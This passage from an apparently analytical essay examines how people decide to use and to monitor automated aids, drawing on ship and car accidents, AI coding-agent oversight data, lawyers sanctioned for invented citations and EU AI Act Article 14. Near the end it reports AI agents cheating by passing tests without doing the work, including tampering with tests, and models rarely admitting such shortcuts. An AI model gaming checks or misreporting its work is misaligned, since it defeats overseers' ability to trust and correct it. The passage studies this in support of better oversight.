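Wiczorek and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are distinct but not independent, and a later article from the group, *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, took the same view. Because both kinds of mistake were equally visible in the experiment, the researchers doubted that false alarms reduce reliance merely by being easier to notice. They suggested that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them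 stop relying on its all-clear. That explanation requires only one kind of trust and a higher standard for doing nothing than for acting. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of green cues on compliance.

### Why compliance and reliance are a different pair

Complying with an alarm and relying on it both come after the decision to use it, because an operator can do either only when the alarm is already on. The operator can also monitor, or fail to monitor, in either case. These two responses therefore divide up the operator's work differently from the two decisions in Drzakowski's thesis.

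| What the operator does | When the alarm sounds | When the alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it without looking | Acts at once | Gets on with other work |
| Looks, then agrees | Confirms the fault and acts | Confirms that all is well |
| Looks, then disagrees | Dismisses a false alarm | Catches a missed fault |
| Rejects it without looking | Ignores the alarm | Acts as if there were a fault |

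Compliance covers the top two rows of the middle column, and reliance covers the top two rows of the last column. The decision to monitor separates the two middle rows from the other two. An operator who monitors closely, reading the gauge before answering every alarm, may comply with all the true ones and so have the same count of responses as an operator who never reads it. Response time helps to tell the two operators apart, as it did in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

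The alarm studies therefore don't show that use and monitoring have different causes. They suggest that monitoring may itself involve two decisions: what to check when the machine signals a problem, and how often to look when it doesn't. Bahner and colleagues found that people who followed a wrong diagnosis watched for unannounced faults as closely as anyone else, which suggests the same thing. If so, dividing the operator's task into two decisions could leave out a third, as well as separate the decisions too sharply.

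### When the operator has no choice about using the aid

Many operators never decide whether to use an aid. Bainbridge identified the tasks left to the operator of an automated plant, and choosing whether to automate the plant is not one of them.

Compulsory use weakens the distinction less than it seems to, because operators often find a way around it. Drzakowski cites Muir's view that people forced to use a system they distrust often go to extremes to avoid it. A clerk who must consult a program can run it after deciding and ignore the answer. An operator who cannot choose whether to start a system can often still choose when to stop it. Taking over after a fault is a decision about use that depends on having monitored the system.

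When use is optional, people who distrust an automated aid tend to leave it off, so a researcher who observes monitoring sees mainly those who trust it. Suppose that trust and checking correlate at −0.5 among all operators, but only the more trusting half, whose ratings cover half the range, choose the aid. Among these users, the correlation would be only about −0.28. Trust would seem to matter less to monitoring than to use, but only because distrustful people had chosen not to use the aid. Researchers can avoid this problem by making some participants use the aid, as Drzakowski did, but then they are no longer studying people who chose it.

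### When monitoring is not a choice

Pressing a button to start a detector is plainly a decision, because it happens at a definite moment and the person can say afterwards that they did it. Failing to watch a gauge for 20 minutes is harder to call a decision, because it usually has no such moment. Drnec and colleagues treat lapses of attention as central to poor monitoring, and note that people often tacitly accept an alarm's silence. Casner and Schooler's airline pilots thought about something else just before an altitude call during a busy arrival, without deciding to do so.

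Chancey and Handley's *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes that trust explains how people depend on a warning system only if the system presents them with a noticeable choice and depending on it involves some risk. An alarm forces the operator to choose, but silence doesn't. By the same reasoning, trust should influence the decision to switch an aid on, which is hard to overlook, more than it influences routine monitoring, which people can neglect without noticing. The two decisions would then have different causes, because operators are aware of making only one of them.

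Drnec and colleagues hoped to predict bad interactions with automation by measuring the bodily signs that accompany decisions, so that a system could intervene before the operator acted. The idea suits a driver who is about to switch the automation on better than one whose attention is drifting, because drifting may involve no decision to detect. Their own argument covers only intentional behaviour.

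People do make choices that determine how much they will monitor. A driver who picks up a phone has chosen a task that takes their eyes off the road. A control-room operator who agrees to fill in for an absent colleague has chosen to look at the gauges less often. These are decisions about phones and colleagues, and the loss of monitoring is a side effect. A theory that treats monitoring as a weighing of trust against effort won't account for them, since the operator may never have thought about the automated aid.

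### The *Royal Majesty*

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people aboard. Within about an hour of leaving, the cable to the antenna of its satellite navigation receiver came loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, which did not account for drift from wind and current. Small letters on the receiver's display indicated the change, but the autopilot kept steering by the estimates. When the ship ran aground, it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

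The NTSB criticized the officers for relying too much on the automated system, but they had not stopped checking it. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, using the position from the same receiver that fed the autopilot, so these checks could not reveal the fault, however frequent they were. The ship had a second, independent radio navigation system that would have exposed the error, but the officers did not regularly compare the two.

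On the evening of 10 June, the day after the ship left Bermuda, the crew also had evidence that did not depend on the receiver. One officer mistook a buoy on the radar for the one he expected. Another did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the officer on watch did not change course. The NTSB listed his failure to act on such cues as part of the probable cause, along with the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment.

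The accident supports the distinction because the officers made a sound decision to use the system and then erred in monitoring it. It also shows that the two decisions become harder to separate over time. Once the cable had come loose, letting the autopilot steer by the receiver was the wrong decision about use, and the officers repeated it for hours. They could have known it was wrong only by monitoring the system properly.

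### A crash at Delray Beach

In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and passed under its trailer, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, about ten seconds earlier. For most of that time the car did not detect his hands on the wheel, and neither he nor the system braked or steered to avoid the truck. The car was travelling at nearly 70 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 55.

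In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It also criticized Tesla for a design that allowed drivers to disengage from driving and for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla had not designed this version to handle crossing traffic reliably, but vehicles could cross this highway from side roads and driveways.

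Both decisions went wrong here, and a better one at either point might have saved the driver. His inattention during those ten seconds would probably have done no harm on a road without crossing traffic, and if he had been watching, he could have seen the truck. The NTSB blamed the driver for not watching, but it mainly blamed the company for the use of Autopilot on an unsuitable road, since the company had left that choice to him. Parasuraman and Riley would call the company's part "abuse" of automation.

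The timing does not fit the usual account of complacency, in which an operator gradually stops watching a machine because it has worked well for a long time. The driver may have formed the habit on earlier trips, but on this one he stopped paying attention within a few seconds, if he was paying attention at all. The sensor measured force on the steering wheel, so the record does not show where he was looking or what he intended. He may have switched Autopilot on and then become distracted, or he may have switched it on because he wanted to attend to something else. In the second case, he decided to use the system and to stop watching the road in a single step.

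## Using and checking AI assistants and agents

People usually give an AI agent a job so they can get on with something else. They may therefore make a single decision to use it and stop watching it, as the driver at Delray Beach perhaps did.

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write answers to requests. An assistant such as ChatGPT uses one to answer questions and draft documents, while an agent also acts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it do things like run code or send messages to other agents.

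Drzakowski's screener pressed a button for one bag at a time and could look at the same image as the detector. A person using an agent hands over a whole task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and the agent may take dozens of steps before it reports back. Deciding to use the agent therefore means deciding what to delegate. The user can then monitor it by approving each step in advance, watching and interrupting, or reviewing the finished work.

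### When checking costs as much as the work

Suppose a task takes a person $D$ minutes by hand. With an agent, they spend $g$ minutes giving instructions and $k$ minutes checking the result. The agent gets the task wrong with probability $e$, in which case the check reveals the error and the person does the task by hand after all. Delegating saves time if

$$g + k + eD < D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k < (1-e)D - g.$$

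If a task takes an hour by hand, writing the instructions takes five minutes, and the agent fails one time in five, checking its work can take up to 43 minutes before delegating stops saving time. If the agent fails three times in five, the limit falls to 19 minutes.

Some checks fit easily within such limits. A lawyer can look up a citation in a couple of minutes, though finding a suitable case might take an afternoon. But someone who wants to be sure that a summary of a 200-page contract omits nothing important has to read the contract, which is the work the summary was meant to save. That person should either do without the summary or accept some risk of an omission.

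Mistakes in a language model's output are also hard to see, because the model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones and omissions leave no trace. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology cases that each combined a lung nodule with a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest and pressing on the lung. Four language models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

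A doctor who read one of those work-ups might find every sentence correct. Reading it more carefully would not reveal the doctor's mistake, which would have been in the wording of the request. The effect ranged from minimal to complete across the seven models in Shin's wider tests. The four models in this experiment included GPT-4o, which is now old.

An assistant's reliability is also harder to learn than a detector's. A user may ask the same assistant to translate a letter, add up a budget and find case law, but can infer little about its reliability on one of these jobs from its record on another. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study faced a simpler version of this problem when aids of different reliability appeared at random.

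### Do experienced users check less?

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. When Anthropic collected its data in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could have all actions approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 used it in more than 40 percent.

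Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, meaning a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

Turning on automatic approval is a decision about both monitoring and use, because the user gives up a check and the agent can then do more alone. Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how users supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

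We can test how far the change of setting could explain the rise in interruptions by itself. Suppose that users interrupt $x$ percent of turns when they approve each step and $y$ percent when approval is automatic, whatever their experience, and that sessions of both kinds have similar numbers of turns. Then

$$0.8x + 0.2y = 5, \qquad 0.6x + 0.4y = 9,$$

which gives $x = 1$ and $y = 21$. Users would have to interrupt one turn in five with automatic approval and one in a hundred without it. If the real gap is smaller, then experienced users must also interrupt more than beginners do under the same setting.

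Interrupting more often does not necessarily mean that experienced users are more watchful. An interruption is a kind of override, so it reveals monitoring only when the user finds something to object to. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where it needs more correction. Not all interruptions correct mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent occurred because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

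The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10 percent of turns. We can't tell from this figure whether they were watching the others. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch in full. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and a user has good reason to leave the desk during one.

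The comparison also depends on who keeps using the agent. People who dislike an agent seldom reach 750 sessions with it, so the heaviest users may have been more willing to let it run from the start. With those reservations, the figures don't fit the simple pattern of the milk plant, where operators who trusted the pump used it more and checked it less. More experienced users delegate more and check less in advance, but they also intervene more during the work.

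A fall in interventions is as hard to interpret as a rise. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An equally attentive user would intervene less often because there was less to correct.

### Expertise in the task

Knowing the agent well is different from knowing the subject well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. A language model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. An accountant who knew nothing about programming could count as an expert if the task was to automate the month-end accounts.

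Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Experts, the people best able to judge the work, handed over more of it at a time than novices did. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

Part of this result comes from how expertise was defined. The signs of expertise included what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so the people rated as experts were, to some extent, the people who checked well. The finding is therefore less useful as evidence about expertise in general, but more interesting as evidence about the decisions to use and to monitor a system, because good checking and heavy delegation went together.

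Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of cases, and everyone else did so in 5 to 7 percent. A novice who cannot see what went wrong can do little except stop using the agent, while a more knowledgeable user can correct it and continue. As in the baggage calculation, how useful an aid is depends on how well the user can check it.

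### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Approving every step may not be the most careful way to supervise an agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39 percent of its overall plans.

The 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because even a perfect checker would approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. The comparison with plans is also not quite fair, because a user may send back a safe plan after changing their mind about what to build.

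The company therefore ran a better test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. At some point in each session, it replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

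A tester who approved the command may not have read it, or may have read it without seeing the danger. The decline over a session suggests that many had stopped reading, since people don't forget in an afternoon what a command does. However, testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Real users might do better, though they also face far more requests.

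Even a conscientious user might decide that reading every request was not worth the time. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and that reading each one properly takes ten seconds. Reading them all takes nearly 28 hours, which is worthwhile only if the one dangerous command would do more than 28 hours' worth of damage. If careful reading still caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the user would spend about 200 hours for each one caught.

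Many users have chosen to receive fewer approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them entirely. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. A user who keeps the default settings now approves far fewer steps than such a user did in January. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capabilities. When developers choose the default, they also make much of the decision to monitor for the user.

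### How much work there is to check

According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and its engineers increasingly direct and review the work. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

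Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024. Forty-five times as much is 4,500 lines, and an engineer who spent eight hours doing nothing but reviewing them would have 6.4 seconds per line. Nobody can review code at that rate as thoroughly as they once wrote it, so engineers must choose which parts to read and leave the rest to tests and other automated checks. According to the filing, Claude already helps review code as well as write it.

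The filing doesn't define "contribution" or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes. Without that share, we can't tell how much of the code engineers change when they review it.

The number of errors a reviewer faces depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes tests of how often agents cheat, meaning that they pass the test of success without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent.

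If an agent had 50 such opportunities to cheat each week, we would expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat about once every two and a half weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 about twice a week and Gemini 3.8 Flash 31 times a week. Gray Swan warns that agents get chances like these many times a day in ordinary work, so even a small rate "adds up to frequent dishonest actions".

The baggage calculation's rule for when monitoring helps sets a high standard for anyone reviewing a mostly honest model. If the model does honest work 99.2 percent of the time, a reviewer who accepts or rejects each result improves accuracy only by being more than 124 times as likely to reject a cheated result as an honest one. If the model is honest 95.9 percent of the time, the ratio must exceed 23. The students who judged the Fort Sill slides achieved a ratio of 5.6. The rule understates the value of monitoring if a wrong rejection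 leads only to a second look, or if an undetected cheat does much more damage than a delay. But a reviewer who is casually suspicious of a good agent can still waste more work than they save.

Cheating is an especially hard error to catch because it tends to satisfy whatever test the user relies on. Someone who checks a program only by running its tests will accept a result that an agent obtained by tampering with them. Asking the agent is also an unreliable check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute questioned models about their own shortcuts, the models called the shortcuts wrong less than half the time.

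### The lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Courts have had to decide where the fault lies when a professional relies on information that a language model invented, known as a hallucination. For example, a model can give a lawyer who needs earlier cases to support an argument a citation with a plausible name, court, volume and year for a case that never existed.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes one lawyer's filings in a New York trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim against his client. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla demanded an explanation, his response itself seemed to come from an AI system and contained another false citation. He blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms", according to Mondaq's *Court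 Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*. Before the hearing on the matter, he filed a further brief that cited another nonexistent case.

By his own account, he found cases for the first brief through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. If each round had independently caught half the invented cases, there would have been 112 at the start for 14 to remain, nearly twice the number of citations in the brief. The reviews evidently caught much less than half, or added more invented cases. Like the hourly position checks on the *Royal Majesty*, they were not independent of the source of the error.

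In February 2026, Judge Failla entered judgment against the lawyer's client without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She wrote that the court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing". His offence was repeatedly refusing to verify what he filed. Even if his whole account were true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read.

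Other courts have taken the same position. A federal appeals court in Denver ordered a lawyer to pay $1,000 over citations that ChatGPT had invented. The court objected to careless use of generative AI but saw "nothing inherently problematic" about using it in legal practice, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026).

In two other cases, courts faulted lawyers over fake citations without needing to establish that anyone had used AI. A lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* said that he had copied two non-existent cases from somebody else's brief. The appeals court in Chicago admonished him anyway, writing that "[o]ur concern lies with trained lawyers failing to check the accuracy" of citations, as quoted in National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). Trusting a careless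 colleague's citations is the same error as trusting a chatbot's. The court also criticized the opposing lawyers, more mildly, for not noticing the fake cases. Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys For Fake Citations* explains that in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another federal appeals court ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each over more than 24 fake citations, although they had not seriously answered its questions about AI.

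The decision to use AI still matters under these rulings. Failla found bad faith partly because the lawyer knew his way of using AI was highly likely to produce false citations. Using such a tool is already a mistake for someone who is not going to check its output. Courts see only the lawyers whose citations turned out to be false, so we can't learn from these cases how often lawyers use AI and check it properly.

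### Why the missing cases are good evidence

Moray and Inagaki warned that a missed failure doesn't prove that an operator monitored too little. A missed invented citation is much stronger evidence of this, because a check that takes minutes would nearly always reveal it. A California appeals court reasoned this way in *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, where a lawyer claimed to have checked four false citations. The court answered that he would have discovered the cases did not exist if he had looked them up by volume and page, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025).

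Even a small sample would have exposed the *Flycatcher* brief. If a lawyer picks five of its 60 citations at random, the chance that all five are real is

$$\frac{46}{60}\cdot\frac{45}{59}\cdot\frac{44}{58}\cdot\frac{43}{57}\cdot\frac{42}{56} \approx 0.25.$$

Five lookups would therefore have found at least one invented citation 75 percent of the time, and ten would have done so about 95 percent of the time. A single false citation is much harder to find by sampling. In a brief with 58 citations, ten random lookups would find it only 17 percent of the time, so the lawyer has to check them all.

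The lead lawyer in an Illinois case from December 2025 used that defence, arguing that only one of the 58 cases in a brief was false. The other side then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims, errors that could be found only by reading the cases. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT to pay $10,000.

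She had known that other partners would review her draft, and they did. But the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. Each of them could assume that someone else had checked the cases. Similarly, having extra pilots in the cockpit had not prevented the San Francisco crash.

The firm had meanwhile shifted its rules from the decision to use AI to the decision to check it. An earlier policy required lawyers to get permission before using AI in a brief. By the time of the offence, they could use it freely as long as they reviewed its output "meticulously". Rules about use can fail too. In Oregon, a lawyer told the court that his office barred AI from legal research. His staff nevertheless found cases through what he called an unverified search engine, and he filed them without checking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently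 Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reports at least 15 fabricated citations. Anyone who had looked them up could have stopped the error, whatever the policy was and whether or not the staff followed it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. It requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that the people who oversee them can, among other things, monitor them and decide whether to use them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

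Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation for anomalies and malfunctions. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and to interpret the output correctly. They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

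The Act lists monitoring separately from the decision not to use a system, but groups that decision with overriding the system, even though the two differ in practice. A recruiter needs to know where a ranking program does badly before leaving it off for an unusual vacancy, but can override its ranking of one candidate only after seeing something wrong with that ranking.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The rules were postponed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Most systems on the market before the new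 dates will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

### Can a law ask people to do what they do badly?

Requiring human oversight may only provide someone to blame. Bainbridge's doubts about human monitors also apply to the Act's overseers, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. If an employer puts such a person in charge of a system that then does harm, the employer can say that a human was responsible, though that person had little chance of preventing it. Having an overseer might even make a poor system easier to introduce, by reassuring people who would otherwise have objected.

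A defender of the Act can reply that Article 14 places its duty on the provider. If competent overseers miss most of the errors in a realistic test, that is evidence that the provider has failed to enable them to monitor the system. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the organization using the system must also make sure its overseers have the necessary competence. And because overseers must be able to decide against using the system, the Act does not rely on monitoring always being good enough.

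This reply answers the objection only if somebody measures how well overseers catch errors. A stop button and a training certificate are easy to inspect, but neither shows that people notice when they need to press the button. The reply is also stronger for some tasks. It is fair to hold lawyers responsible for looking up their citations, because they can reliably check each one in a few minutes. But a clerk who has to approve hundreds of automated decisions a day, for a manager who complains about every refusal, may have no real opportunity to reject any of them, even with the legal power to do so.

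## Which remedies act on which decision

To choose a remedy, an employer has to know where the errors start. People may be leaving a good aid switched off, failing to check one that is on, or mishandling what the checks reveal. For example, a clerk who has no time to reject any of the system's output needs a smaller caseload, and a course on automation bias would change very little. A remedy for one kind of error can also make another worse.

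### Telling people how accurate the aid is

When people leave a good aid off because they misjudge how well it performs, showing them the scores can correct the mistake. Scores don't address a student's wish to earn the reward personally, however, and most students in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues still preferred their own answers after learning that the computer was far better.

Accurate scores can also discourage checking. In the simulated flight that Skitka described to NASA, the aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students who used it estimated 81 percent on average. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much, yet followed most of the wrong ones. If the experimenters had told them the true figures, the students would have had more accurate beliefs and even less reason to check. The experimenters had already told them that the gauges were always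 right, which was the fact they needed for checking.

### Explaining when and why it fails

Screeners who decide that the detector is bad have no reason to switch it on for the next bag, but if they decide that it struggles with crowded suitcases, they can keep using it for other bags.

*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) tested how such beliefs affect trust. In the experiment, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage with aids of differing reliability. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more than others did when the aid's reliability rose or fell. This difference disappeared when the researchers altered what people took to be the cause of the aid's errors. They concluded that blaming errors on something outside the aid helps people learn in which situations it is less reliable. But the experiment measured trust,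 so it doesn't establish that people would switch the aid on at better moments.

Knowing where an aid fails could improve both decisions. Suppose a detector is wrong on 15 bags in 100, and 12 of those errors fall among the 30 most crowded bags. It is then right on 60 percent of the crowded bags and about 96 percent of the rest. The careful checker from the earlier calculation, who corrects 60 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones, reaches 89.75 percent accuracy by checking every bag. Checking only the crowded ones gives

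$$\frac{67 + (18 \times 0.95) + (12 \times 0.6)}{100} = 91.3\ \text{percent},$$

with less than a third of the work. On the other 70 bags, the detector has so few errors that this checker would spoil more answers than they corrected. The advantage would shrink if crowded bags also made the detector's errors harder to spot, as they probably did in Drzakowski's experiment.

An explanation of why an aid fails may reassure people too much. Dzindolet et al. (2003) reported that students who had seen an aid make mistakes distrusted even reliable aids, unless they knew why the aid might err. Knowing the reason made them rely on the aid more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

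### Fewer false alarms, less reliable silence

Designers who took the base rate into account, as Parasuraman and Riley wanted, would often make alarms for rare faults less sensitive. In the pressure-vessel example, the strict setting gave about 90% fewer false alarms than the lenient one but missed nine more of every 100 faults.

If operators answer every alarm, they catch nine more faults with the lenient setting than with the strict one. If the lenient setting's false alarms lead them to ignore more than one alarm in eleven at random, they catch more faults with the strict setting, provided they answer all of its alarms. So a less sensitive alarm can protect the plant better if operators respond to it more reliably.

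Under the stricter setting, a silent alarm also hides a fault about once in 10,000 checks, up from about once in 99,000. By the square-root rule, operators should look at the gauges themselves about three times as often, but they will probably look less often. In the experiments by Dixon and colleagues and by Wiczorek and colleagues, people whose alarm gave many false warnings relied less on its silence, so removing the false warnings should make them rely on it more.

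### Letting trainees see the aid fail

The best evidence that training can change monitoring comes from the spacecraft simulation in which Bahner and colleagues recorded what people opened. They warned all 23 engineering students in their analysis that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the group, the aid also failed to announce two of ten faults during training. The experimenter reviewed the students' own records of the faults with them to make sure they had noticed the failures.

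In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent did not respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures. The second group had also checked the system more while the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

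Three faults later the aid missed another fault, and the two groups did about equally well (22 and 18 percent failed to respond). The first group had learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training. The training therefore helps mostly with the first failure on the job, which matters a great deal if that failure could kill somebody. Every group in the experiment received a warning, so the warning may have helped too.

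The training did not improve how students checked the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings and were about equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which members of the same research group staged wrong diagnoses during training instead of missed alarms. Those trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. Trainers apparently have to stage each kind of failure they want people to look out for. This is practical for an aid with two functions, but somebody who uses an AI assistant for many different jobs would need a much longer course.

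Staged failures may also make an aid look worse than it is. A trainee who sees two failures in ten might reasonably expect the aid to be poor, and a reliable aid offers few chances to correct that impression quickly. In Lee's pasteurization experiments, trust fell at once and recovered slowly. Bahner and colleagues' students could not turn their aid off, so we can't tell whether the training would have discouraged some of them from using it.

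### Teaching, ordering and prompting people to check

Teaching people about automation errors is easier than staging failures for them to experience. In a second study in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students the same flight simulation and a similarly fallible aid, either alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's output and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify it, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

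| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error, and told they must verify | 2.59 |

The lesson significantly reduced commission errors, but the order to verify did not. Students who had just heard about commission errors still made them in more than two out of five cases. The lesson had no detectable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. Perhaps people remember a lesson more easily when an instruction appears on the screen than when nothing happens.

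Skitka also displayed the word "Verify" next to every instruction for half the participants, and gave some pilots a co-pilot to help watch the instruments. Neither made a difference. The co-pilots had to do 75 multiplication problems at the same time, so they couldn't give the instruments their full attention, but real co-pilots have other work too.

"Verify" appeared whether the aid was right or wrong, so it didn't help people tell which instructions to check. The permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent had the same weakness. A display of the aid's state is more useful because it changes when the state does. On the *Royal Majesty*, small letters on the receiver were the only direct sign that it had lost its satellite signal. A large message when the signal was lost would have given the officers a reason to compare the receiver with the other navigation system.

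But somebody has to notice the message. The crew of the L-1011 near Miami missed an altitude chime and kept descending while they worked on a light bulb. If designers make every change conspicuous, they create another alarm with its own false warnings, which operators also learn to ignore.

### Ten minutes of manual work

*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested temporarily removing the automated aid. Participants flew three 30-minute sessions of a three-task simulation like the one from 1993, and every group caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes.

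In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people whose detection had fallen below a set standard had to. A control group kept the automation throughout. Once the automation was back on, both groups with a manual period caught significantly more of its failures than they had before. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

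The manual period may have worked by reminding people what a fault looks like, by giving them practice at responding, or by breaking their routine. An aid whose reliability keeps changing also breaks the routine, and in the 1993 experiment people monitored such an aid much better than one with constant reliability. The design can't separate these explanations, but an airline could use manual periods without knowing which is right. Manual periods also partly address Bainbridge's worry that operators lose the skills they need to take over.

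Having only the people who are monitoring badly do the task by hand for a while seems more efficient than having everyone do it, since the others can keep using the aid. Identifying those people requires a record of how many of the aid's failures each person catches. A laboratory aid fails often enough to provide this record, but a good autopilot might not fail once in a pilot's working year, so an employer would have to stage failures to find out who needed the manual period.

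During the ten minutes of manual work, the operator loses the aid's help and the workload rises, so a sensible schedule would avoid manual periods during the approach to a busy airport. Some pilots already choose to switch off the autopilot to keep in practice, so their manual flying should not be logged as disuse.

### Watching the driver

Tesla emailed drivers before they first used its city-street system, telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and avoid complacency. According to research that Nordhoff cites, some users of Tesla's systems still drove hands-free, manipulated the wheel to look attentive, or slept. The product's name may have contributed. In a survey comparing the names of five driver-assistance systems, people were most likely to think that taking their hands off the wheel was safe with the one called "Autopilot".

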